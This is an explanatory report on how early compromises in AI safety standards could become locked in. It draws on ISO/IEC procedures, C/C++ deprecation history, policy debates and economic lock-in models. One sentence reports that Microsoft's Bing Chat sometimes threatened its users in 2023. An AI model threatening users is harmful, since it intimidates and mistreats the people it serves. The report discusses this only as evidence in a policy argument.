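# How Early Compromises in AI Safety Standards May Become Locked In

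## How technical standards are made, revised and removed

A technical standard is an agreed written specification or procedure, issued by a recognised body, that others follow and that buyers, inspectors and courts use to judge their work. Standards define the thread of a screw, the meaning of a statement in a programming language and the steps of a laboratory test. Over the past few years, governments, standards bodies and AI companies have started writing similar documents for AI safety. These cover how developers should manage risk, how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and when stronger safeguards should apply.

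Committees that write standards often agree on something their members regard as second best or temporary, and leave the improvement to a later edition. Some of these provisional compromises disappear at the next revision. Others survive for decades, although most people concerned would now replace them, because switching, or agreeing on what to switch to, is too expensive or difficult. This kind of survival is called lock-in. AI safety standards look exposed to it because they are being written before the methods have settled. Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues (2023), in *Repurposing the Wheel*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warned that a standard tied to one AI architecture may not stay useful for long. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes the formal process as slow compared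 with the pace of AI development.

### Who writes standards

The usual formal definition of a standard, reproduced by Croatia's standards body HZN, is a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" for common and repeated use. According to a note to the definition, standards should be based on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience. But the defining criteria are procedural, so a weak compromise that went through the procedure is as much a standard as a good one.

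The main writers of international standards are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), private organisations whose members are national bodies with equal votes. They handle information technology through a joint committee, JTC 1. Its subcommittee SC 42 writes AI standards, and another, SC 22, contains the working groups for the programming languages C (WG14) and C++ (WG21). One reason to compare AI standards with those for C and C++ is that the same institution produces both.

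Europe's regional bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write standards that EU law relies on, including a set for the EU's AI Act that is running late. In the United States, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write American National Standards and oversees their procedures. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, publishes its own guidance, such as its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. Its information technology laboratory also develops standards by ANSI's rules, under NIST's *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025).

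### From draft to published text

The *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), which took effect on 5 October 2026, set out the procedure both organisations use to make international standards. A project starts with a proposal, usually from a national body. The proposal needs a two-thirds majority of the participating members who vote, and four or five of those members, depending on the committee's size, must also commit experts to the work. These experts then write a draft in a working group. According to ISO's guide to voting, they take part as individuals and do not represent their countries.

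The draft next goes to the full committee, where national bodies comment on successive versions until the chair judges that there is consensus. The Directives define consensus as general agreement, without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part" of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity, and sustained opposition is not a veto. The leadership must try in good faith to resolve it but may record the objection and proceed.

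Two formal ballots can follow, one of twelve weeks on the enquiry draft and one of six weeks on the final draft. In each, the text passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions and "no" votes without technical comments do not count. If the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical change, the committee can skip the final ballot. Once a text passes the final ballot, nobody may make technical changes to it, and the secretariat files the comments for the next review. A country can therefore vote for a text it thinks is flawed and have its objection noted while it waits for the next edition.

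Deadlines add to the pressure to compromise. A project is automatically cancelled if it has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, unless it gets an extension, which is allowed once and for up to twelve months. A committee that cannot resolve its technical disagreements in time can instead publish a stopgap.

ISO and IEC offer two main alternatives to a full standard. A Technical Specification suits a subject still under development, or a draft that failed to win enough support as a full standard, and it needs a two-thirds vote. A Publicly Available Specification meets an urgent market need and passes by simple majority. It lapses after at most six years unless the committee has converted it into another type of document. A Technical Specification has no maximum lifetime. The committee must review it within five years of first publication and may then confirm it unchanged any number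 of times.

A rule with an expiry date lapses on that date unless someone acts. A review clause requires the rule to be reconsidered but leaves it in force if nobody wants to change it. Full International Standards fall under the same review rule as Technical Specifications. ISO (2026) announced in a letter that, from May 2027, "stability dates" chosen by each committee will replace periodic review. The first such date can be up to five years away, and each confirmation can add up to twelve more. A standard published in 2027 could therefore remain unchanged until 2044 after a single confirmation, although the committee may reopen it at any time.

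The American rules lean further towards expiry. Under ANSI's (2025) requirements for accredited developers, a standard on the ordinary maintenance schedule is due for revision or reaffirmation within five years. If neither happens within ten years, it loses its status as an American National Standard. Reaffirmation restarts both periods. An expired standard loses only its official status, and people can keep using the text.

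### How a feature ends

Revising a standard often means removing something from it, and programming languages have the most explicit vocabulary for this. Features are phased out in four stages: warning, deprecation, removal from the text, and disappearance from use.

Programmers get warnings from both the standard and their compilers. The introduction to the ISO C standard alerts them to usages that are valid now but may clash with later additions. Compilers, which translate source code into something a machine can run, also print messages when they find a discouraged construct, often years after the committee has acted. Programmers may never see these messages. *Review Annex D for C++26* (Meredith, 2025), a survey of every deprecated feature in C++, describes one case in which two major compilers had a warning but left it off by default. In a show of hands, only about a third of the committee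 members in the room knew the setting that turned it on.

Deprecation is formal notice that a feature is still valid but may be removed later. *Comment on Proposed Trigraph Deprecation* (Wong, Tong and colleagues, 2009), a paper from IBM, opposed deprecating trigraphs, an old set of substitute character codes. It quoted the C++ definition of the time, under which a deprecated feature was binding in the current edition but "not guaranteed to be part of the Standard in future revisions". The C standard uses "obsolescent" for features that the committee may consider withdrawing but keeps because they are widely used.

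Committees have disagreed about what labeling a feature deprecated commits them to. Miller (2000), in *The meaning of deprecation*, reported that some C++ committee members took the label as a statement of intent to remove the feature, while others saw it as advice to programmers about a feature that might stay forever. He also pointed out that the definition seemed to guarantee that every feature without the label would stay forever. The committee settled the matter only in 2013, when it redefined a deprecated feature as an identified candidate for removal. A paper before WG14, the C committee, complained that the committee had voted out important features because the text marked them obsolescent.

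Removal deletes the feature from the next edition. Wong and colleagues wrote in 2009 that "Very little is actually ever removed" from the C++ standard, but they were advocating a position, and the committee has since become more active. Meredith found that only two of the 29 deprecated features in the 2023 edition had carried the label since before the 2017 edition. At each review, the committee removes the feature, restores it to full standing or leaves it deprecated for another cycle. For the 2023 edition, it restored several uses of one C++ keyword that it had deprecated three years earlier, after compiler vendors told the C committee that some of those uses were essential.

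Even after a feature is removed from a standard, nobody is obliged to stop using it. In the C++ standard, WG21's *Zombie names* clause reserves the names of deleted library components so that vendors can keep supplying them. According to Meredith, vendors make full use of this freedom and may do so indefinitely, until their customers have moved. Those customers and everything they have built are the installed base. How long a stopgap lasted therefore depends on whether one counts until its deprecation, its removal from the text, or the end of the last working program that uses it.

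### How a voluntary document gains force

Most standards are voluntary when they are published. The simplest way to make one binding is a contract in which the buyer cites the standard and the supplier agrees to meet it. Government procurement does the same on a larger scale. Under FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, providers must meet security controls published by NIST to sell to the government.

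Certification lets buyers check whether a product meets a standard. It is one form of conformity assessment, which Narayanan and colleagues describe as demonstrating that a product or organisation meets specified requirements, through testing, inspection, auditing, certification and accreditation. Certification can make a voluntary scheme influential without legal backing. LEED, a rating standard for environmentally sustainable buildings, spread widely across North America in this way.

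Law gives standards their strongest force. A regulator can write its own standard, as the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) does for workplaces. Speakers at the workshops behind *Repurposing the Wheel* said that this process has seven stages and can take ten to twelve years, and that the agency relies heavily on what consensus bodies have already produced. A legislature can also cite an existing document. In the European Union, a harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows it receives a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies may choose not to follow the standard, but they must then show compliance on their own.

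Each of these routes makes later changes harder, because suppliers must renegotiate contracts and auditors must rewrite checklists. Where a law cites a particular edition, that edition remains the legal requirement even after a committee publishes a better one, until lawmakers or regulators update the reference.

### The kinds of AI safety standard

Management standards prescribe how an organisation should run itself, including who is responsible for risk, what it must document and how it reviews incidents. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system that an auditor can certify, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework gives voluntary guidance on similar matters. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* notes that standards bodies began with shared terminology and then moved on to documents of this kind. Management standards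 can stay valid while the technology changes because they specify little about how safe any given model must be.

Evaluations are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do, for example whether it can find and exploit flaws in software. Their designers must decide which tasks to include, how many attempts and which tools the model gets, and what score should cause concern. In 2024 NIST listed shared testing and evaluation practices among the subjects that were both urgent and ready for standardisation, but said that techniques for interpreting a model's inner workings needed more basic science first. Government AI safety institutes, such as the UK's, run evaluations themselves, so a formal standard may be based on their methods.

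Thresholds determine which models a rule applies to, or when an obligation begins. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model falls under a rule; the EU's AI Act set one at 10^25 arithmetic operations. A compute threshold is easy to check, often before training ends, but computation is only a rough measure of danger. A capability threshold is an ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. It tracks danger more closely, but depends on evaluations good enough to detect the ability.

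Company safety frameworks are policies in which a developer publishes its own capability thresholds and the safeguards it will attach to them. They are standards only in a loose sense, since one firm writes the text and can change it without anyone else's consent. They resemble what ISO's *International standards and "private standards"* (2010) calls private standards, which may be valid for their purpose but do not follow the rules of formal international standard-setting. Regulators and standards committees can still borrow from a company's framework, which can make the firm's choices much harder to change.

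### A test for lock-in

An old standard can still be a good one. A choice counts as lock-in here if a better option is known, the responsible body could formally revise the choice, and the old choice stays because switching or reaching agreement would be difficult or expensive.

This report counts an alternative as better if most of those who have to live with the standard would pick it when starting afresh. A worked-out proposal or a rival already in use is good evidence of a better alternative, while a general feeling that something is ugly is not. Defenders of the old C++ character codes argued partly that no complete substitute existed, and to the extent that this was true, the codes' survival was not lock-in.

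Committees seldom lack the formal power to revise a standard, since they can reopen the text whenever they choose. The firmer evidence concerns the difficulty of changing it. Users must rewrite, retest or recertify what they have, and the committee must agree on a new text. Under the ISO/IEC ballot rules, a little more than a quarter of the votes can block a new text, so an old one may survive even when nearly every member wants to replace it, if they want different replacements.

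A standard can be confirmed repeatedly without change because its choices are good or because they are locked in. Both causes can be present in ANSI's "stabilized" standards, which are exempt from the five-year review cycle. To qualify, a standard must cover mature technology that is unlikely to need revision, and it must be required for existing implementations or for reference. ANSI bars safety and health standards from this category. Telling the causes apart requires evidence beyond the vote, including minutes, objections, failed proposals, and members' reasons for leaving the text alone. Where a choice has both real merits and a large installed base, the question is whether it would survive if switching cost nothing.

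## Four views on setting AI safety standards early

People who write about AI policy disagree over whether to set safety standards now, and much of the disagreement is about what happens to a standard after a committee or legislature adopts it. Some expect a rough early standard to become difficult to change, so they would wait for better science or keep the standard narrow. Others expect it to improve, because using a standard produces the evidence needed to correct it. Defenders of stability argue that a long-lived standard often serves its users well, and that people who worry about lock-in mistake satisfied users for trapped ones. Some critics think governments and companies are more likely to weaken or postpone early safeguards than to get stuck with them.

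The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, describes the problem as an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities grow quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Authors rarely fall entirely on one side, and several of the texts below support more than one view.

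### Wait for the science, or keep standards narrow

NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) starts from the premise that a voluntary standard achieves something only if organisations find it practical enough to adopt. A standard grounded in tested science is more likely to be adopted, while one that gets ahead of the science "may prove unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". NIST ranked subjects by readiness, which lets narrow standards go first, and did not recommend a general delay. Methods for testing AI systems mostly rank as ready, while the datasets used in the tests still need more scientific work. A committee following this approach could agree on how to run and report an evaluation, and leave the choice of test questions for later.

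Large companies supported this part of NIST's draft. Business Roundtable, an association of more than 200 chief executives of leading US companies, told NIST in May 2024 that standards bodies should not move faster than the science, so that companies keep room to innovate. Its members run some of the largest developers and deployers of AI, which would have to comply with the standards that committees wrote. The association wanted the science to come first, but it did not oppose standards and asked for them to arrive in good time.

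In the law review article *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) explain that a committee that writes a standard before anyone has built and tested the technology has to guess what users will need. The resulting standard may find no adopters. If adopted, it may work badly and give only an illusion of safety.

Their main example comes from computer networking. In the late 1980s ISO promoted Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a network architecture that its committees had planned in advance with the backing of many governments. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open group of engineers, approved protocols after seeing working implementations. OSI proved far too complex to be practical, and the IETF's protocols won.

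This history supports only half of the case for waiting. It shows that a premature standard can be bad, but OSI was not widely adopted, so it locked nobody in. Showing that bad early standards become hard to change requires examples that were widely adopted.

Two examples that Mueller and Yoo take from legislation come closer. European officials spent more than a year drafting the AI Act on the assumption that each AI system would serve a particular use. ChatGPT's release then forced lawmakers to rework the draft to cover general-purpose AI, which delayed it. The second example is the threshold for training computation, which appears in both the AI Act and SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047's threshold was ten times as high as the AI Act's. A few months after the veto, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which reportedly matched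 advanced Western models with considerably less training computation, though some analysts dispute the estimates of its training costs. Other new techniques improve a model by using more computation when it answers a question, which a training threshold does not count. Both measures allowed officials to amend the threshold, but only through formal procedures that take time.

Mueller and Yoo's remedy is voluntary private standards, which they think committees can revise faster than governments can amend laws. They concede that standards bodies face much of the same delay, because open participation and consensus take time. ISO and IEC allow three years for a project, which suggests the delay is substantial.

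Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, made a similar argument about binding rules. According to *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026), it told the government in October 2024 that pre-emptive rules based on typical uses and harms would probably be either ineffective, since the harms were unknown, or too restrictive. In August 2025 it urged the government to pause its plans for mandatory guardrails until the government had looked for gaps in existing law.

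These authors mostly argue that early standards will be poor and say less about why a poor standard would stay in place. Voting rules and legal citations may be part of the reason, since they make a standard hard to revise. Finding out whether such obstacles preserve many bad standards in practice would require looking at the historical record.

### Start with rough standards and improve them through use

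In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Karnofsky (2024) accepts that premature regulation could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress, but he thinks waiting for firm evidence would take too long. To assess whether AI might help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, researchers would want to know which steps it could assist, for which weapons and for which people. Because the worry concerns future systems, they have no examples to study or incidents to count, and firm answers may arrive only after dangerous systems exist. Risk management in other industries took decades to mature, and Karnofsky considers it unrealistic either to halt AI development for that long or to let it continue without safeguards.

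Karnofsky proposes that AI companies develop safety standards the way software companies develop products, by releasing an early version, learning from its faults and improving it. Some developers have already taken this approach with their safety frameworks, which he calls "if-then commitments". The early ones were openly provisional: OpenAI labelled its framework "Beta", and Google DeepMind described its own as exploratory. Karnofsky would like critics to worry less about how thinly companies justify these documents and more about how often they revise them, and whether they eventually settle the questions they list as open. By December 2024 he had seen few public revisions, so companies were not yet doing well by his own test. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her, which matters because companies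 like these would write the commitments he favours.

Karnofsky does not think legislators can simply copy the method. A company can publish a new version at any time, but each change to a law requires a new political battle, perhaps under a different balance of power. Creating an agency is also hard to reverse. He suggests laws that require companies to publish risk practices with certain general features, such as third-party audits, but let the companies decide the details. Governments could also set up institutes that publish advice without enforcement powers, then expand or reduce their role as their credibility becomes clear. The purpose is to avoid "getting stuck with requirements based on immature ideas about risk management". He shares the concern that early standards will become hard to change, but applies it mainly to legislation.

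Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) go further in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, arguing that insisting on strong evidence before regulating makes the evidence harder to obtain, because the companies that would be regulated hold much of it. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the faults but never published a report on what had caused them. Companies also have a legal reason to avoid writing down dangers, since opposing lawyers may use the documents in court. Researchers tend to study the harms that are easiest to measure. Unless developers have to record and report what they find, much of the evidence that sceptics ask for will never exist.

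The argument depends on the difference between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they do it, for example by making them register a model, assess its risks or report incidents. In food law, an ingredient ban is substantive and a compulsory nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak science can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing knowledge. Of the fifteen process measures they list, they judged that the EU had fully adopted nine by February 2025 and the United States one, a government AI institute. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points on which AI researchers from around the world agree,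 also calls on policymakers to establish evidence-generating reporting systems for frontier developers.

Casper and colleagues defend compute thresholds on the same basis. They agree that computation can be a poor proxy for danger. But if crossing a threshold only requires a company to register its model, a badly placed threshold creates some unnecessary paperwork. They say there may be no other workable proxy until governments can evaluate models well.

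This makes the threshold a provisional compromise with a stated condition for replacing it. But nothing in the argument ensures that anyone will replace it once the condition is met. Crossing a threshold can also have heavier consequences than registration, as it does under the AI Act. Casper and colleagues answer a related worry, that reporting duties will grow into burdensome regulation, by arguing that people would have to decide on each further step and would do so because the evidence had persuaded them. That reply works less well against lock-in, which happens when people fail to make a decision.

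Their case is stronger where the technology itself is becoming harder to change. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that Governor Newsom requested, uses the internet as an example. Engineers designed its early protocols for a small, trusted community. Academics warned about security in the 1970s, and in 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a self-replicating program that compromised between 5% and 10% of connected machines within a day. Morris was convicted, but the vulnerabilities remained. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that by the time the internet had become a commercial network involving many more parties, the flaws "had effectively become locked in". If they are right, postponing a safety standard closes off some options, because the product keeps developing without it.

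The internet is therefore evidence for both sides of the argument. Mueller and Yoo praise the early protocols because engineers had shown that they worked, while Bommasani and colleagues criticise the security conventions that came with them. A design can succeed in early use and still lock in a weakness that matters only once it has many more users. However, the case does not show that an early security standard would have done better. Bommasani and colleagues also acknowledge that developers can test AI in isolation and control its deployment more closely than the internet's designers could.

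Several recent proposals show what starting with rough standards would involve. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) calls on standards bodies to first choose provisional benchmarks, within about a year and from existing academic work, for watermarks, the hidden signals that mark content as AI-generated. Regulators could then set numerical requirements, for example that a detector should catch at least 90% of marked content after someone has altered it, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Enforcement in high-risk areas would follow over two to four years. Those who would rather wait have reason to worry about this sequence, because a benchmark picked for its availability would by then be part of regulatory guidance and of the tests that companies submit to.

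*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) presents its guidance as a starting point for standard-setting and warns against treating it as a finished standard. Its model is the TOP Guidelines, a set of openness rules for scientific publishing that a committee proposed in 2015. Thousands of journals and organisations used them, and a substantially updated version followed in 2025. The provisional text improved through use, but this took ten years. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, notes that AI capabilities shift significantly every few months. It also reports that industry urgently wants standards bodies to move faster, a demand NIST has tried to meet with "Zero Drafts", preliminary texts that those bodies can develop further. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that security requirements should be in place before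 vulnerable systems spread widely, and that the process should include regular review.

### Treat stability as a service to users

A standard is useful partly because it does not change. A company that has trained its staff, written its contracts and tested its products to fit a standard benefits as long as the standard stays the same. The company's reluctance to switch can look like lock-in even when it has weighed the alternatives and prefers what it has. Defenders of old programming-language features, such as IBM's committee members in the trigraph dispute, have made similar arguments for decades. Few writers on AI policy make the full argument, though several make parts of it.

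Yoo comes closest, describing standards as "enabling infrastructure" for AI products that pass through many hands. One company may supply data, a second train a general model, a third adapt it to a task and a fourth offer it to customers. With standards, each company knows which checks it is responsible for and what information it can expect from the others. Business Roundtable likewise says that agreed standards create the certainty companies need for deployment. Both argue for having standards, but neither says that an existing one should stay unchanged. But if standards are valuable because they create shared expectations, every company in the chain must adjust to each revision, including those that gain nothing from it.

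Defenders of stability can also argue that critics should compare an old standard with achievable alternatives. Mueller and Yoo cite the economist Harold Demsetz, who in 1969 criticised rejecting a real arrangement because it falls short of an unattainable ideal. They use the point to defend private standard-setting in general, but it also applies to a particular standard. A committee can always imagine a better text, but it needs to know whether its members would agree on one and users would adopt it. Yoo similarly argues that standards should measure AI against how people now perform the same task, not against zero risk.

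The best evidence for this view is voluntary adoption. Mueller and Yoo argue that when standards compete, adopters can choose the practices that work best. If they are right, a standard that keeps its users probably works better than its competitors.

That inference is weaker when users are less free to leave. In a footnote, Mueller and Yoo quote the legal scholar Errol Meidinger, who observed that practical power often constrains exit, and that many firms accept private standards to avoid serious economic losses rather than because they want to follow them. A supplier whose largest customer demands a certificate is in this position, as is a company that could show compliance with EU law by another route but would have to build the whole case itself. Counting adopters does not distinguish satisfied users from trapped ones, so users who had a practical alternative would provide better evidence.

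### Guard against weakening and delay

People who worry that early safeguards will be hard to change assume that the safeguards will last long enough for this to matter. Casper and colleagues doubt that powerful industries will let them last that long. They describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that companies used in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Companies funded or promoted research that cast doubt on the risk, then argued publicly that the evidence was too weak to justify action. To show how similar the AI debate is, Casper and colleagues print three unattributed statements calling for more evidence: one from a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action and one from members of Congress opposing California's AI bill in 2024.

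Someone who says the evidence for a new risk is thin may be honest and correct, so using the same words as the tobacco industry does not prove the same motives. Bommasani and colleagues, who also use that industry as a case study, state that they do not mean to suggest AI companies share its motives. In their account, state governments tried to respond assertively to the harms of smoking, but weaker federal regulation overrode them. A weak early rule can thus do damage by displacing a stronger one, which would both weaken the standard and lock in the weaker version.

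*AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) argues that the language of standards can itself support delay. AI companies describe their own evaluations as though these were agreed standards, which gives the evaluations the authority of a consensus process they never went through. Because there is little agreement on which test suits which purpose, a company can also choose the tests that favour it. One of the paper's examples is US Senate testimony in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared AI with aircraft and cars, said that the science of testing AI was in its infancy, and called for funding to improve it. Abdu and Jacobs interpret this as a case for delaying regulation. Amodei's premise is much the same as NIST's, so the advice to wait for better science can be sound and also suit a company that would prefer not to be regulated.

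Recent policy offers firmer evidence than rhetoric. Yoo, who broadly welcomes the turn towards growth and innovation, records changes in several jurisdictions:

- In January 2025 President Trump replaced the Biden administration's executive order on AI with one aimed at removing regulatory barriers.
- In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, a delay that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 has since made law.
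- Australia's government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in 2024, and later announced that it would not proceed with them "at this time".

In each case a government changed course while the rules were new or not yet in force. Few companies had rebuilt their products around the rules, so few had a stake in defending them. The more likely danger may therefore shift as a rule ages, from governments weakening or reversing it to inertia locking it in.

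Less prominent documents may fare better. NIST wrote its 2024 standards plan to carry out the executive order that Trump later revoked. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025) reissued it in April 2025 with only minor editorial updates. But a plan costs companies very little, so its survival is weak evidence of how a demanding safeguard would fare.

### The questions of fact that divide the views

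People in this debate also differ over values, such as how much risk to accept for faster innovation. But much of the disagreement is about five factual questions, and the history of older standards is relevant to all of them.

1. Do provisional compromises last? Those who would wait expect many of them to outlive their purpose, while those who would start rough need committees to replace them reasonably soon. Survival alone cannot decide the matter, since defenders of stability expect good standards to last too.

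2. Does evidence of danger speed up revision? Starting with rough standards depends on use producing evidence and on evidence producing change. Casper and colleagues argue mainly for the first step. The history of internet security suggests that the second can fail, because the 1988 attack demonstrated the vulnerabilities publicly and they persisted anyway.

3. Who delays revision? If users with large investments hold it up, they may be protecting something they value, and cheaper ways to switch would help. If the delay comes from companies that a stricter rule would burden, reformers would need to limit those companies' influence over the text. Mueller and Yoo doubt that industry acts as a bloc, since chip makers, cloud providers, model developers and application builders want different things. Their disagreements could still prevent a committee from settling on any replacement.

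4. Do AI standards behave like older ones? Abdu and Jacobs describe a field in which new benchmarks appear constantly and few win general acceptance, which is nearly the opposite of lock-in. Mueller and Yoo point out that an AI system can follow one country's rules without affecting systems elsewhere, whereas a computer network needs common protocols. Both observations suggest that AI standards are easier to replace. They apply less well to a threshold in a statute or a certificate that buyers demand, either of which can persist without any technical need for uniformity.

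5. Which safeguards against lock-in work? Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to be able to replace the measure behind a threshold as well as its value, so that a law could stop using computation altogether. *AI Security Priorities* relies on regular review, which may leave an outdated test in force. An expiry date would clear the test away, but it would also let a good safeguard lapse whenever its opponents could block renewal. People who mainly fear hardening will therefore tend to prefer expiry dates, and people who mainly fear weakening will tend to prefer review clauses.

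## Can a worse standard outlast a better one? The economic argument

Since the 1980s, economists have tried to explain how sensible people can adopt a standard, come to prefer another, and still keep the first. Their explanations do not require anyone to be careless or dishonest, but they rest on assumptions that critics have attacked and that may not hold for safety standards.

Most of this work starts from increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. Adoption can improve the technology itself, because users find faults and makers correct them. Adoption can also help users directly. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, gives the example of a railway, which gets more value from a track gauge that connecting lines share.

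### How an early lead becomes permanent

The economist W. Brian Arthur worked out the consequences in a model that he circulated in 1983 and published in 1989. In the early version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Users arrive one at a time in random order, and half of them lean towards A and half towards B. Each must choose on arrival, because the old equipment has worn out, and each keeps that choice for good.

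Suppose a B-leaning user values A at 8 plus the number of people already using A, and values B at 10 plus the number already using B. An A-leaning user starts at 10 for A and 8 for B. In an empty market, everyone follows their own taste. But a B-leaning user picks A once A leads by more than 2 users, because that lead outweighs the initial preference. The table shows what happens as seven users arrive.

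| Arrival | Leans towards | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | Users of A and B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 8 | A | 1 and 0 |
| 2 | B | 9 | 10 | B | 1 and 1 |
| 3 | A | 11 | 9 | A | 2 and 1 |
| 4 | A | 12 | 9 | A | 3 and 1 |
| 5 | A | 13 | 9 | A | 4 and 1 |
| 6 | B | 12 | 11 | A | 5 and 1 |
| 7 | B | 13 | 11 | A | 6 and 1 |

From the sixth arrival on, every newcomer chooses A, which extends A's lead. If the same seven people had arrived in a different order, with the three B-leaning users first, B would have led by three and the other four would also have chosen B.

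According to *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online exposition, the critical lead equals the user's initial preference divided by the value each additional user adds. Here that is 2 divided by 1, or 2. If each extra user added only 0.1, A would have to lead by more than 20. Until one side gets far enough ahead, the gap moves up or down at random, as if by coin toss. Arthur showed that, with probability one, the market eventually settles on a single technology.

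Diminishing returns have the opposite effect. Hydroelectric power becomes costlier as it spreads, because builders run out of good dam sites. Such a technology becomes less attractive when it gets ahead, and in Arthur's model the two competitors end up with equal shares.

Neither technology is better overall in the seven-user example, so nothing is lost when A wins. Users lose out when conditions change after the early choices, which Arthur considered the most common real case. Suppose every user after the seventh leans towards B. The eighth gets 14 from A and 11 from B, and chooses A. Everyone who follows does the same, although each would be 2 better off if B had won the same early lead. A subsidy of just over 3 would persuade the eighth user to take B. Once twenty more users have joined A, the next one would need just over 23. Arthur's real examples include the programming language FORTRAN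 and the narrow gauge of British railways, and engineers originally chose both for sound reasons.

The model leaves out a lot. Its users cannot wait, and nobody owns A or B or sets a price for them, so nobody stands to profit from helping the better technology catch up. Arthur noted that A and B can share the market if returns level off, for example because there is little left to learn from further use. But in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), he found that lock-in can get worse when users form rational expectations about what later users will choose.

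### Waiting for someone else to switch

In Arthur's model, users never reconsider their choice, but a standards committee usually deals with people who already use the old standard and could move to a new one together. In a 1985 article, *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked whether an industry in that position could get stuck with an inferior standard.

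They showed that a worse standard could not outlast a better one if the companies had identical preferences and complete information. Suppose two companies would both gain from switching together, and neither wants to be alone on either standard. If one switches, the other does better by following. The first company can predict this, so it switches. The same reasoning applies to more companies deciding one after another.

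The result can fail when companies are unsure what the others want. A company that mildly prefers the new standard may be willing to switch after others but not first, because it could end up alone. If every company is in this position, none of them switches, even though they would all gain. Farrell and Saloner called this excess inertia. Talking to each other solves the problem when all the companies want the change, but it can make the inertia worse when some of them do not.

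Their next article, *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), added an installed base, the existing users of the old standard. When users have to switch gradually, the first to adopt the new standard suffer most from being incompatible with everyone else. Later adopters benefit from their move, but the early ones have no reason to consider that benefit. An industry may therefore keep the old standard even when switching would be better overall.

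Farrell and Saloner also described the opposite error, excess momentum. New users may rush to a new standard without considering the losses of the existing users they leave stranded. So even if an installed base explains a delay, the delay may not be a mistake. Suppliers can also use a temporary price cut to keep a competitor out permanently.

### The keyboard dispute and three degrees of path dependence

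The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous example of a supposedly inferior standard. In Arthur's account, Christopher Sholes arrived at the layout in 1873 because it made the typing bars approach from different directions and jam less often. Remington produced about 1,000 of the machines. Employers bought them, typists learned on them, and other manufacturers copied the layout. August Dvorak invented a rival layout in 1932 that was reportedly 35% faster.

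The economic historian Paul David made the case famous in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). He argued that few typists learned Dvorak's keyboard layout because machines that used it were hard to find, and that those machines were hard to find because few typists had learned the layout. He repeated a claim that retraining a typist paid for itself within ten days, and concluded that competition had driven the industry too early into "standardization on the wrong system".

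The evidence that Dvorak's layout is much better is thin. According to the Library of Congress (2023), the US Navy tested the keyboard and reported a 74% rise in production after some training. But Dvorak was then a naval commander whose job was to find ways to speed up production, so the test was hardly independent. The General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, announced its own experiment in January 1956 and decided a few months later to keep QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior.

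The government's decision is also hard to reconcile with David's explanation. A large employer could buy the machines and train its typists at the same time, so neither step had to wait for the other.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis turned from the keyboard to the theory. Path dependence means that present outcomes depend on past choices. They distinguished three degrees of it:

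- First-degree path dependence does no harm. An early choice has lasting effects, but nothing better was available. Someone may part their hair on the left for life because of a whim, and lose nothing by it.
- Second-degree path dependence involves regret. The choice turns out to be inferior, but nobody could have known this at the time, and changing it is now costly.
- Third-degree path dependence is an avoidable error. People knew, or could have known, of a better alternative that was achievable at a reasonable cost, and they did not take it.

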